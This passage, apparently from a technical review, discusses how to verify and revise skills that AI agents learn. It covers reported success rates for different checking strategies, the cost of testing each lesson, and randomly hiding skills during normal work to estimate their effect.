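Li's survey concludes that checking skills when they are added and repairing them later are important in many systems, and that the quality of the check matters too. Some checking usually seems better than none, but more doesn't always help. When EDV's two reviewers were added to the four-run version of ReasoningBank, success on the shop tasks rose only from 86.0% to 86.4%, while building the memory took 14% more tokens. Two reviewers also reject more correct lessons than one does.

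Checking lessons only against failures may do harm. In Skill-V's tests on household tasks, agents with a fixed skill library succeeded 73.4% of the time. The success rate was 68.8% when skills were added but not revised, and 67.2% when they were revised only in response to failures. The full system, which also learned from successes that broke a skill's criteria, reached 95.3%. These figures come from separately trained models, so the small differences among the first three may be noise.

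The right amount of checking also depends on how often the agent will use the lesson. If a lesson raises the success rate by 10 percentage points and the agent uses it 50 times, the gain is about five extra successes, too few to justify 706 test runs. Reusing the same runs without a lesson as the baseline for many lessons saves money, as SkillGen does for its successive versions. But if those baseline runs happen to go unusually badly, all the lessons will look good.

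Developers can also compare runs with and without a lesson during normal work. *The Regression Tax* describes a method called ASSAY, which hides skills at random to estimate the effect of each one. If a coin toss decides whether the invoice agent sees its lesson about waiting, slow sites and hard tasks should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference in success rates estimates the lesson's effect. Hiding the lesson also produces runs without it, which would be missing if the agent always followed it. Detecting a 10-point effect still takes hundreds of runs, but the agent would have done them anyway. A lesson such as "never submit the payment twice" is too risky to hide, so a developer would have to test it on a copy of the payment system.
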